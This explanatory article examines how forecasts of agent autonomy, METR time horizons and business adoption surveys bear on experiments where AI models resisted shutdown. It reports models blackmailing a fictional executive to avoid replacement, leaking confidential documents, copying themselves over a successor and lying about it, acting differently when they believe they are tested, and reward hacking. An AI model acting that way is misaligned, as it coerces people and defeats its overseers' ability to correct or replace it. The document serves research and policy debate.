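# Forecasts of AI agent autonomy and adoption in the dispute over AI self-preservation experiments

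## Why a dispute about AI blackmail turns on forecasts of deployment

An AI agent is an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code or sending email. Unlike a chatbot, which produces an answer for a person to read, an agent works through a series of steps towards a result, some of which change things outside the conversation. In 2024 and 2025, several research groups ran experiments in which language models, working as agents in made-up offices and computer systems, resisted replacement. Some copied their own files over a successor's and lied about it afterwards, and some threatened the person about to shut them down.

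Researchers disagree about what these experiments imply for real workplaces. They disagree partly about whether a model that misbehaves in a contrived test would do so elsewhere, and partly about how people will use the models. A model can't blackmail anyone by email unless somebody has given it an email account, let it read compromising mail and allowed it to send messages unchecked. The dispute therefore also involves evidence about how long agents can work alone, how many firms use them and how closely staff supervise them, as well as forecasts of how these will change.

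### The June 2025 experiment

The best-known of these results came from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. In May 2025 its safety documentation for a new model, Claude Opus 4, described a simulation in which the model blackmailed a supervisor to prevent its shutdown. In June the company published a fuller study of 16 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and other developers.

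Each model played "Alex", an agent that oversaw email at a fictional company and could read all corporate correspondence and send messages without human approval. The researchers gave it the emails as structured text. In an earlier demonstration, Claude Sonnet 3.6 had operated a real desktop with a mouse, but that setup was too cumbersome to repeat hundreds of times. Alex could learn from the emails that an executive, Kyle Johnson, was having an affair and planned to decommission it later that day and install a replacement. In the main version, Alex was also assigned the goal of serving American interests, and the emails showed the company turning away from that goal.

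The researchers then wrote emails meant to make blackmail look like the only way to protect the goal. The emails implied that colleagues had already tried and failed to change Johnson's mind, that the chief executive and the board were out of reach, and that anyone likely to succeed Johnson agreed with him. This concentrated misbehaviour in one category that the researchers could count and compare across models.

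The researchers varied two motives, the threat of replacement and a conflict of goals, and ran 100 samples per model in each setting. To test a goal conflict without a threat, they used a second story in which a supposed rival company asks Alex for confidential blueprints.

| Setting | Behaviour counted | Highest rate | Lowest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal conflict and replacement threat | Blackmail | 96% (Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash) | About 0% (Llama 4 Maverick) |
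| Replacement threat only | Blackmail | 86% (Claude Opus 4) | About 0% (four models, among them GPT-4.1) |
| Goal conflict only | Leaking documents | 100% (Claude Sonnet 3.6, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash) | 4% (Claude Sonnet 3.7) |
| Neither | Blackmail or leaking | 1% (one leak by Llama 4 Maverick) | 0% |

In the last row, models that came across the affair with no threat and no goal conflict did not use it for blackmail, so knowing the secret was not enough to cause the behaviour. The middle rows show that the results also depended heavily on the details of the scenario, with GPT-4.1 blackmailing in 80% of samples when it faced both a threat and a goal conflict and in roughly none when it faced only the threat.

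Two further tests are relevant to deployment. When Anthropic's researchers added plain instructions not to use personal affairs as leverage, Claude Opus 4's blackmail rate fell from 96% to 37%, which is still far too high. When they asked the model to first consider whether it was in a test, it blackmailed in 55.1% of the cases where it stated that the situation was real, compared with 6.5% of those where it stated that it was in an evaluation. The researchers tentatively inferred that more realistic settings might produce higher rates, but warned that a model's written reasoning may not reflect what drives its output.

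The researchers knew of no case of this behaviour in real deployments of any company's models. They considered the exact scenarios unlikely but possible, and called the present probability of such consequences "very low". They also acknowledged that the setup was artificial. It forced the models to choose between failure and harm, and it put the affair right next to the shutdown plan in the emails, which may have nudged the models to use everything they had read. But the researchers expected the risk of *similar* situations to grow as companies deploy agents at larger scale and for more kinds of work. This is a loose forecast of deployment, and much of the study's practical importance depends on it.

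### Six conditions, and how far a forecast reaches

Taken apart, the main blackmail scenario has six ingredients:

1. The agent is free to act without review.
2. It has access to sensitive information.
3. It has an assigned goal.
4. It encounters a threat to its operation.
5. It holds leverage over a particular person.
6. It finds no acceptable alternative.

A forecast of deployment bears directly on the first two, since an organisation chooses them when it sets an agent up. It bears only partly on the third, because anyone who deploys an agent gives it some task, but "your primary goal is to serve American interests" is a much stronger instruction than a request to sort invoices. (The runs with only a replacement threat showed that the goal isn't strictly necessary either.) Anthropic's advice to users matches these three conditions: requiring human approval for actions with irreversible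 consequences, limiting what the agent can read about the people it deals with, and being careful about giving it strong instructions to pursue a particular goal.

The fourth is partly routine, because developers often replace their models. It is unclear whether the agent would find out, and whether anything in its training or instructions would make the replacement matter to it. Leverage depends on what the agent can access and on how people behave. An agent that reads all the mail of a large firm will presumably find something compromising sooner or later, but surveys of AI adoption don't measure how often this happens. The experimenters had to construct the absence of alternatives by hand, and neither measurements of agents' abilities nor counts of their users show how often it would occur on its own.

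A simple product makes the division of labour clearer. The expected number of real coercion cases in a year is roughly

$$N \times q \times p$$

where $N$ is the number of agent deployments, $q$ is the share of them in which all the conditions hold, and $p$ is the probability that a model resorts to coercion when they do. Anthropic's experiment is evidence about $p$, for models of 2025 in one constructed setting. Adoption forecasts are about $N$. Forecasts of autonomy and access are about some of the factors inside $q$.

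If, to use invented numbers, $p$ is one half and the conditions coincide in one deployment out of ten million, then a hundred thousand deployments give 0.005 expected cases and a hundred million give five. Anthropic's researchers could therefore call the exact scenario unlikely and still expect the risk to rise, without contradiction. But even a very large $N$ may produce no cases if developers train $p$ down to almost nothing, or if agents in real offices nearly always have some honest way to object.

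The emphasis on deployment also comes from how little anyone knows about $p$. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) write that researchers at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research analysed permissions, affordances and deployment context in *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) because they judged the role of models' capabilities and propensities too poorly understood. That is a reasonable way to do something useful, but it doesn't improve our knowledge of $p$.

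### The argument from forecasts

Nobody in the dispute lays out the whole argument as a list. Assembled from the pieces that its supporters use, it goes like this:

1. Agents will be able to carry out long tasks without help.
2. Organisations will adopt them.
3. Those organisations will grant them autonomy and access to sensitive systems.
4. Competition will wear down human review of what they do.
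5. So the conditions of the blackmail scenario will arise in real workplaces.

The usual evidence for the first premise is the *time horizon*, a measure from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. It measures what agents can do but not whether anyone lets them do it, and each of the next three premises needs its own evidence.

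*Adoption* in the second premise means a person's or organisation's decision to use a technology. It is easily confused with *intensity of use*, the share of work, hours or decisions in which they then use it. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor cite a survey which found that 40% of US adults used generative AI in August 2024. Most of them used it infrequently, so this came to between 0.5% and 3.5% of work hours. An accurate adoption figure can therefore be a poor guide to how much work agents do, and especially to how much they do unsupervised.

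The third premise depends on *granted autonomy*, which is how far users let an agent act without approval rather than how far it could act. Granted autonomy is also separate from access. A firm might let an agent run freely inside a sealed test environment that holds nothing sensitive, or let it read the entire mail archive but send nothing. The blackmail scenario requires both autonomy and access, and evidence that one is growing doesn't show that the other is.

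*Human review* is a person's check of an agent's action or output before it takes effect. A supervisor who reads logs at the end of the day oversees the agent, but too late to stop a threatening email from reaching its target. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* treats approving every action as impossible once agents carry out longer and more complex chains of actions. It recommends human decisions at defined points, matched to the action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity, with requirements that loosen as an agent proves reliable. On this account, the first premise partly supports the fourth, because longer tasks reduce review even without competitive pressure. The recommended approach could still miss blackmail, because many firms would probably class a short internal email as low-risk and let it through.

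*International AI Safety Report 2026* gives cautious official support for the role of competition. It states that the likelihood and severity of loss-of-control outcomes depend heavily on where and how organisations deploy AI systems, including the permissions they grant, such as authority to execute code, initiate financial transactions or communicate with other systems. It adds that deployers may face pressure to spend less on safeguards when these are costly or slow to develop. This supports the third and fourth premises as possibilities, but the report does not estimate how quickly review will disappear.

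Even if all four premises hold, the conclusion follows only for the conditions that an organisation controls. The premises don't establish that there will be a compromising secret, or a situation with no honest way out. For those conditions, the argument depends on there being so many deployments that a rare coincidence occurs somewhere. This reasoning is plausible for the claim that the conditions "will arise at least once", but much weaker for the claim that they "will arise often".

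### How the disputants use deployment evidence

In April 2025, before Anthropic's blackmail result was public, Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist who chairs the International AI Safety Report, discussed the future of AI agents in a recorded talk, *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*. He presented METR's finding that the length of tasks the best systems could complete was doubling every seven months, and said that extrapolating the curve meant human level in five years. Five years at that pace is between eight and nine doublings, or a factor of about 380, which would take a system from one-hour tasks to tasks of nine or ten working weeks. He cautioned that nobody has a crystal ball and that METR had measured one particular family of tasks. He also described a "huge commercial incentive" to build agents that plan over longer periods, because replacing human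 jobs requires it.

Bengio also cited experiments on self-preservation. In one, by Apollo Research, a model read in its files that a new version would replace it, copied itself over the new version, and claimed ignorance when questioned. Bengio remarked that the trigger was ordinary, since every AI system gets replaced eventually. This is the best available argument that the fourth condition will be common, and it doesn't depend on a forecast.

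Bengio added blackmail to his argument the following month, at a California legislative hearing on 27 May. His slides, *Frontier AI Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, presented the Claude Opus 4 blackmail result alongside the seven-month doubling and a forecast of "human level within 5 years". He told legislators that companies were investing massively in more agentic systems, which "can go on without human oversight for a longer time" (CalMatters, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection*, 2025). He also said that there was no immediate danger.

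Bengio cited a forecast and tied it to the experiments himself, but he didn't use it to calculate a probability. His slides describe loss of control as a risk of "extreme severity" and "unknown likelihood", and he appeals to the precautionary principle on that basis. He uses the trend to argue that a dangerous future is plausible enough to prepare for. That is a weaker claim than a prediction, and the later evidence review by Uuk and colleagues fits it fairly well. They assessed 19 empirical studies and rated the evidence for both self-preservation and agency "weakly plausible", a grade for the quality and direction of the evidence that they explicitly distinguish from a probability. None of the 19 studies had high external validity, meaning confidence that its results carry over to real-world settings.

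Aengus Lynch, one of the researchers on the Anthropic study, said nobody had seen such blackmail in production because current agents had limited permissions. He said they could read emails but not send them, needed human approval for actions, and ran in sandboxed environments. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reproduced this explanation in *Tales of Agentic Misalignment*. Lynch cited no forecast, but if his explanation is right, a forecast that agents will gain permissions is also a forecast of harm, because lifting the restrictions should allow the coercion they have been preventing.

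How much follows depends on whether he was right that limited permissions explain the lack of real cases, and there are other possible explanations. Lynch himself said that getting models to blackmail wasn't trivial and that the team had to make the scenarios increasingly detailed before they did. Real agents may almost never have faced such situations, in which case looser permissions would change little. There may also have been too few agents for a rare coincidence to have shown up yet, or a case may have gone unnoticed. His description of agents in mid-2025 also looks too uniform. Anthropic wrote in its introduction to the study that AI systems were increasingly making decisions and taking actions for users through coding environments and email clients. Limited permissions are probably part of the reason, but the lack of cases isn't enough to tell how large a part.

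Mowshowitz made the forecast that Lynch left out. He thought that agents in mid-2025 would take hostile actions only if a user was richly "asking for it". He expected people to do this more as they connected agents to critical systems, and to deploy the agents anyway because they were too valuable to go without. He gave no dates or quantities for these predictions, so they are hard to score.

Narayanan and Kapoor use deployment evidence to reach the opposite conclusion. Their spring 2025 essay addresses misalignment in general and does not discuss the blackmail study. They write that worries about misalignment often presume that AI systems will make high-stakes decisions without human oversight, whereas they expect AI to spread through the economy over decades and human control to remain central to its deployment. In their account, organisations give a system consequential work only after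 it has performed reliably on less critical work. If that is right, the third premise is false in the settings where an AI system's failure would do the most harm, whatever happens to time horizons.

The two sides are closer on the fourth premise than this suggests. Narayanan and Kapoor expect that if a person must approve every action, that person will usually become a rubber stamp, or a less safe competitor will win. Narayanan gave an example of nominal control at the same California hearing, whose agenda lists him and Bengio on separate panels (California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, *Automated Decision Systems and Frontier Models*, 2025). Toronto used an AI tool to predict when beach water was safe. City staff were supposed to make the final decision, but as far as journalists could tell they never overrode the tool, and beaches stayed open on most of the days when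 the water was unsafe. The tool only made predictions and could not send messages, so the case bears on agents only by analogy, but it is a sceptic's own example of human review that was ineffective in practice. He and Kapoor disagree with Bengio about what will replace step-by-step approval. They expect auditing, monitoring, restricted access and automatic fail-safes to take over, and only some of these would stop an email before it was sent.

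## How task horizons are measured and how fast they have grown

The claim that agents will be able to carry out long tasks without help rests mostly on one series of measurements. Bengio's seven-month doubling comes from Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), whose METR paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the time horizon. Their trend starts in 2019, and they noted that growth might have sped up since 2024. They also forecast that if their results generalise to real software work, within five years AI systems will be able to automate many software tasks that take people a month. Since then, METR has enlarged its set of tasks, corrected an error in its statistics and nearly run out of tasks that the best models fail.

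### From timed tasks to a trend line

METR first measures how long its tasks take people. It pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt them as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools that the AI agents get. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, so if one person takes an hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours long. If nobody has finished a task, a researcher estimates its length.

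According to METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, these contractors have about five years' relevant experience on average but start each task without knowing the project. METR therefore treats a two-hour task as one that a new hire or freelancer could finish in two hours. Someone who already knew the project might need much less time.

Most of the published results come from Time Horizon 1.1, a suite of 228 tasks that take people anywhere from about a second to more than 20 hours. METR wrote 66 short tasks for the suite and took 157 from HCAST, a collection of software tasks, and five from RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems. Each task is self-contained, and a program can check the result.

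METR then runs a model on every task, typically six to eight times, inside a *scaffold*, software that gives the model tools and manages its steps. Each attempt counts as a pass or a fail. Before publishing, reviewers look for *reward hacking*, where a model passes by exploiting the scoring program rather than solving the task, and re-score any affected runs.

The next step turns these passes and fails into a curve. METR (2026), in a March note on its modelling assumptions, gives the probability that a model completes a task of length $L$ as

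$$p(L) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\ln h - \ln L)}}$$

where $h$ and $\beta$ are two numbers fitted separately for each model. When $L$ equals $h$, the exponent is zero and the probability is one half, so $h$ is the 50% time horizon. The slope $\beta$ sets how fast success falls off as tasks get longer. METR chooses the pair that makes the observed results most probable, and gives less weight to each task in a large family of similar ones, so that twenty variants of a problem don't count as much as twenty unrelated problems.

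The same two numbers give the horizon at any other success rate $p$:

$$H_p = h\left(\frac{1}{p} - 1\right)^{1/\beta}$$

At 80%, the term in brackets equals one quarter, so the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon if $\beta$ is 1 and about a tenth of it if $\beta$ is 0.6.

A model's time horizon is not a sharp boundary between tasks it can and cannot complete. METR estimated GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes on its original task suite. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

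Finally, METR takes the models that were the best available when they came out and fits a trend to their horizons by release date:

$$H(t) = H_0 \times 2^{t/d}$$

Here $H_0$ is the horizon at the start, $t$ is the number of days since then, and $d$ is the doubling time. The trend is a straight line on a logarithmic scale. METR also tried linear and hyperbolic trends on models up to March 2025, and the exponential fitted much better. METR doesn't use an S-shaped trend because it has seen no slowdown, and without one the data barely constrain where the curve would level off.

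### The series from GPT-4 to Claude Mythos Preview

METR (2026) re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models on the new suite in its January release of Time Horizon 1.1. The values below come from that release for models up to Claude Opus 4.5 and from the March note for Claude Opus 4.6. The journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026) reports the interval for Opus 4.6 in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*.

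| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 121 minutes | 74 to 201 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 101 minutes | 58 to 170 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes | 117 to 480 minutes |
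| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 minutes | 170 to 729 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 11 hours 59 minutes | 5 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | Early 2026 | Roughly 16 hours | At the limit of the suite |

When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks. METR's *february 2026 progress report* (2026) had already described the suite as nearly saturated. If a model passes almost every task, the suite can't distinguish a horizon of 20 hours from one of 100.

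On 20 November 2026, METR published an update with longer tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays The Information's report that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the doubling time is roughly 3.6 months. These figures are rounded, second-hand and given without intervals, and the tasks differ from those behind the table, so treating "a week" as the next entry in the same series would be a mistake.

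### Why there are several doubling times

The speed of growth depends on where the trend starts and on which tasks METR uses. The January release gives doubling times for both suites, in days:

| Models released since | Original suite (170 tasks) | Time Horizon 1.1 (228 tasks) | Growth per year at the 1.1 rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 195.8 (162 to 223) | 196.5 | 3.6 times |
| 2023 | 165.3 (129 to 211) | 130.8 (107 to 161) | 6.9 times |
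| 2024 | 108.9 | 88.6 | 17 times |

METR did not rerun the models from before 2023 on the new suite, so the 196.5-day figure combines old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 with new ones for all later models. The other rows show how much the doubling time depends on the choice of tasks. Moving to the new suite cut the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the trend line steeper although the models were the same. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty. The trend since 2024 is also based on very few models, as only 11 in all of Time Horizon 1.1 were the best available at the time.

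METR's formula assumes that a task's difficulty for an AI system rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a human needs to complete it. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, the statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without that assumption. They found that difficulty hardly rises between two and 30 minutes, then climbs almost steadily. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. GPT-4o's horizon was only five or six minutes, so a trend that starts in 2024 includes the easier range, which may explain some of the trend's speed. It can't explain all of it, because horizons kept growing fast after they passed 30 minutes.

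METR's March 2026 correction lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. A 20% cut is about a third of a doubling, or only one or two months of progress at the rates in the table. The correction removed a penalty on steep slopes (regularisation) from the fitting procedure. The penalty had made every curve a little too flat, which overstated the 50% horizons of strong models. The January values, including the 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, predate the correction.

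Whether the faster pace will last depends on its cause, and the evidence about the cause conflicts. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR investigated Anthropic for 11 weeks and found that its models' scores on an internal capability index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI assistance with the research and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano find that rising spending and other inputs explain much of it. The acceleration could reinforce itself if METR is right, but it should fade when spending slows if Imas and Garicano are.

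### Checking Bengio's extrapolation

The seven-month figure that Bengio used in April 2025 can be tested against models that came later. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with its horizon of 60 minutes, came out on 24 February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.5 followed 273 days later. With a doubling time of 207 days, a little under seven months, the trend formula gives

$$60 \times 2^{273/207} \approx 150 \text{ minutes}$$

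Projecting the task horizon over these nine months gives about 255 minutes with the 131-day doubling time and about 508 minutes with the 89-day one. METR measured 320 minutes, with an interval of 170 to 729. Growth was about twice what a seven-month doubling time implied, and closest to the 131-day rate.

The comparison isn't quite even, because only the seven-month rate was a forecast. METR published the 131-day and 89-day rates after testing Claude Opus 4.5 and included that model in the fits. The seven-month rate also came from the earlier task suite. On that suite, METR put the earlier model at 56 minutes and Claude Opus 4.5 at 289, while doubling every 207 days (about seven months) would have put Claude Opus 4.5 at 140. The forecast falls short by about as much as it does on the later suite, but METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.5 on the earlier suite, 110 to 1,268 minutes, includes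 it.

Two models are also too few to establish a trend. An increase from 60 minutes to 320 in 273 days implies a doubling time of 113 days. But even if Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon is held fixed at 60 minutes, the doubling time could be anywhere from 76 to 182 days, depending on where the true value for Claude Opus 4.5 falls within the newer interval.

Later results point the same way, though. Claude Opus 4.6 appeared about 350 days after Claude 3.7 Sonnet. If the task horizon doubled every 207 days, it would have been a little over three hours by then. METR's estimate is 12 hours, and even the lower end of its interval is five. For 20 November 2026, the same formula gives a bit more than eight hours, compared with the reported working week.

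So on software tasks like METR's, Bengio's extrapolation was too slow. It implies 380-fold growth over five years, which would take about three years if horizons doubled every 131 days and about two if they doubled every 89 days. This faster growth does not support his further step from a longer horizon to "human level". METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude, so AI could improve rapidly at software and still perform very poorly elsewhere. The month-long horizon that Kwa and colleagues forecast could also arrive years early, since a working month is only about two doublings beyond a working week. But there is much less support so far for the condition they attached, that results generalise to real work.

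### How far to trust the long estimates

Very few of METR's tasks are long enough to test current models. Time Horizon 1.1 has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, none over 30 hours, and METR has human completion times for only five of them. *how to game the metr plot* makes a similar complaint about the one-to-four-hour range, which the best models passed through in 2025. That range had only 14 tasks, and their topics were public, so a developer could have prepared a model for them, perhaps by accident. The writer Nathan Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the people METR timed were a very small and biased sample of METR's peers.

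METR mostly accepts the point about numbers. In its note on modelling, it treats task selection as the largest source of uncertainty, often a factor of two in either direction. Enlarging the task suite lowered the upper bound on Claude Opus 4.5's task horizon from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times.

To check for gaming, METR recalculated the horizons using only tasks it had kept private. Most models' 50% horizons moved by 5% to 10%, but Claude Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost entirely because the calculation left out the five RE-Bench problems. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR suspects that the drop shows how much a few tasks can matter. This is a reasonable answer to the suspicion of cheating, but it supports the other half of the objection, since a handful of problems accounts for almost five hours of the best-known result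 of early 2026.

The human times are noisy too. METR calculates that 80% of individual timings fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates within a factor of four. The longest task times are probably overestimates, because the highest values in noisy data usually are. Correcting for this might lower the best models' horizons by around 30%, although METR can't rule out no reduction at all or one as large as 60%.

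The curve fitting can also give a model a shorter horizon when it performs better. Claude Opus 4.6 occasionally fails very easy tasks, which makes its fitted curve shallower and moves the 50% point to longer tasks. When METR recalculated the model's horizon as if it had passed every task under 15 minutes, the horizon fell from 12 hours to nine.

A twofold error in a time horizon equals one doubling, or three to seven months of growth. That is small next to the rise from 3.5 minutes to several hours since GPT-4, so the long-run growth is not in serious doubt. But it is large enough to hide a change of pace from one year to the next, or to create the appearance of one. Claude Opus 4.6 scored twice as high as the previous leader, which had come out two months earlier. David Rein of METR calls the measurement "extremely noisy", and Lee concludes that nobody can yet say whether that acceleration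 is real or a statistical artefact.

### Half the time is a low bar

In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the cognitive scientist and AI critic Gary Marcus objects that METR's headline numbers are for 50% success, and an employee who failed half of their assignments would not work unsupervised for long. He also points out that nobody has data at 95% or 99% success. Horizons at different success rates can be very far apart. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that on the original suite the model had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes.

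That gap is larger than a simple model of failure would predict. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) also highlights the difference between METR's two horizons. If success had a half-life, with the same chance of failure in each successive minute of human work, the 80% horizon would be about a third of the 50% horizon. For Claude Opus 4.5 it was less than a tenth. Part of the discrepancy came from METR's methods, because the regularisation error lowered the 80% values, and other reasonable curves would raise them by up to 100% for recent models.

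METR replies that the 50% and 80% horizons grow at very similar rates, and that it expects the same at higher reliability. Measuring a 99% horizon would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken ones could spoil the result. METR's reply addresses how fast the horizons grow, but Marcus's complaint is about how long they are, which is what a firm needs to know when deciding whether to drop human review. METR's chart gives Claude Mythos Preview an 80% horizon of about four hours, so a firm that delegates four-hour tasks to it should still expect one in five to go wrong.

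### Clean tasks and messy work

METR's tasks are tidier than most real work. Witkin lists differences that METR's own paper acknowledges: a program scores the result, no other agents are involved, resources are seldom scarce, and mistakes rarely carry a penalty. Someone also has to decide what needs doing before timing begins. METR's original study found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and METR later found that their performance dropped substantially when people judged the whole result instead of an automatic check. METR replies to the objection that horizons in other domains also grow exponentially, from different starting levels.

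The November 2026 update began to test this directly. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, describes two tasks that call for judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Kapoor, who expects AI to spread slowly and under human control, welcomed the change and was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks.

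Office work is closer to the blackmail scenario than either of those. METR noted in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), its announcement of the first results, that models could not reliably handle even remote executive assistance. More than a year later, results from ShellBench, a benchmark whose tasks involve emails, calendars, receipts, chats, outdated information and phishing attempts, suggest that this is still a weak point. UA.News' *AI agents failed over a third of everyday tasks*, citing TechCrunch, reports that the leading agents failed more than a third of their attempts. The best of them, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in all three identical runs on less than half of the tasks. Agents broke at least one safety requirement in 15.7% of attempts. In a task about handing over a laptop, for instance, they failed to conceal a confidential bank token in 18.6% of attempts.

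ShellBench has no human timings in that account, so there is no way to place these results on METR's scale. But they make it hard to argue that an agent with a week-long horizon in software could run an executive's inbox for a week. (They don't show that firms will hold back from trying.)

### Real research tasks at OpenAI and Google

The strongest counter-evidence comes from records of real work inside AI companies. In September 2026, OpenAI published success rates for agents on its own research tasks, sorted by how long each task would take a person. The technology writer Ramez Naam initially read the rates as flat. Two months later, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) extended the series, which no longer looks flat. Between March and October, estimated success rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Success also varied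 widely by kind of work. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that run finished models.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam now makes the more defensible claim that agents are improving at real work much more slowly than forecasters expected. He calculates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure already includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous or unsolvable assignments and faulty tools. Horizons on METR's scale are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. He also finds that the gap between agents' performance and forecasts is growing.

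Part of the gap arises because METR's times are those of a skilled outsider, and an expert in the field might be up to ten times faster. A full tenfold adjustment would shrink a 33-fold gap to about threefold, though the right adjustment is presumably smaller for many tasks. Naam also infers his benchmark figures rather than using METR measurements. He starts from models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a composite of many benchmarks, and applies a rule of thumb that five points correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. That rule may not hold for models beyond the range in which METR could check it.

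OpenAI's four percentages may also explain why the two sides read the same company's records so differently. Fitting METR's curve to them, with each band of task lengths placed at its geometric midpoint, gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and about 2.2 hours in October. This is a doubling roughly every five months, slower than METR's recent trend but faster than the one Bengio used. The 80% horizon from the same fit rises only from about 13 minutes to 16. These estimates are only rough, because the curve is fitted to just two bands and the 80% values lie far below the shortest task in either. Still, agents can get much better at occasionally finishing long tasks while barely improving at reliably finishing short ones. For the first premise of the argument from forecasts, this means that the claim that agents can carry out long tasks is becoming true faster than the claim that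 they can do so without help.

### Difficulty, running time, permission and motive

A 16-hour horizon describes an amount of serial human labour, not how long an agent can work unsupervised, as METR (2026) explains in a January note by one of the original paper's main authors. Agents typically finish a task several times faster than a person would.

An agent can also run for a long time without having a long time horizon. METR treats a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because many people could split the work between them. Overseeing a company's email is mostly work of this kind. Blackmailing Kyle Johnson in Anthropic's experiment required the agent to read a few messages, connect the affair with the shutdown and write a reply, which would take a person well under an hour. Claude Opus 4, which blackmailed him in nearly every sample of the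 main version, had a time horizon of 101 minutes. Models in 2025 could therefore already carry out this kind of coercion. Longer horizons make it more likely only if they lead organisations to deploy more agents or to give them work that requires more access.

Task horizons don't measure whether organisations will let agents work unsupervised. In METR's tests, an agent works through a task within set limits on time and output, while a firm can require approval at any step. *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*, a newsletter article about the Claude Mythos Preview result, argues that a new record won't by itself persuade American companies to hand over control.

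Success on METR's tasks also doesn't show what a model's motives are. In Anthropic's blueprint test, Claude Sonnet 3.6 always leaked the documents, and its successor, Claude Sonnet 3.7, hardly ever did. No one could have predicted that difference from how hard a software problem each model could solve.

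## What surveys of business adoption count

An agent's ability to carry out long tasks matters for the dispute only where organisations use agents, and most of the evidence on their use comes from surveys. Estimates of business "adoption" published between mid-2025 and mid-2026 ranged from under 10% to 81%, mainly because the surveys counted different things. A firm may count as an adopter because someone there has tried AI, because it is piloting an agent, or because it has scaled one up in some department. Far fewer surveys cover how much of a firm's work agents do, or whether they act without review. Of these five measures, only acting without review is a condition of the blackmail scenario, and it is among those with the least data.

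### Five estimates for the same few months

*Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a note for the Federal Reserve, compares three American surveys from the end of 2025. The largest is the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which samples 1.2 million firms and gets about 20,000 responses every two weeks. The Real-Time Population Survey covers individuals, and the Survey of Business Uncertainty covers senior executives. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) gives a second version of the Census figure that weights firms by number of employees.

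| Estimate | What it counts | Survey |
|---|---|---|
| 18% | Firms using AI in any business function | Business Trends and Outlook Survey |
| 32% | The same, with firms weighted by employment | Business Trends and Outlook Survey |
| 41% | Workers using generative AI for their jobs | Real-Time Population Survey |
| 54% | Share of the workforce at firms that use large language models | Survey of Business Uncertainty |
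| 78% | Share of the workforce at firms that use any AI | Survey of Business Uncertainty |

Firm size explains part of the spread in adoption figures. About 95% of American firms have fewer than 50 employees, while the 0.9% with 250 or more employ over half the workforce. Large firms also use AI more. According to the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), 37% of firms with at least 250 employees use it. The adoption rate is therefore higher when firms are weighted by number of employees than when each firm counts once.

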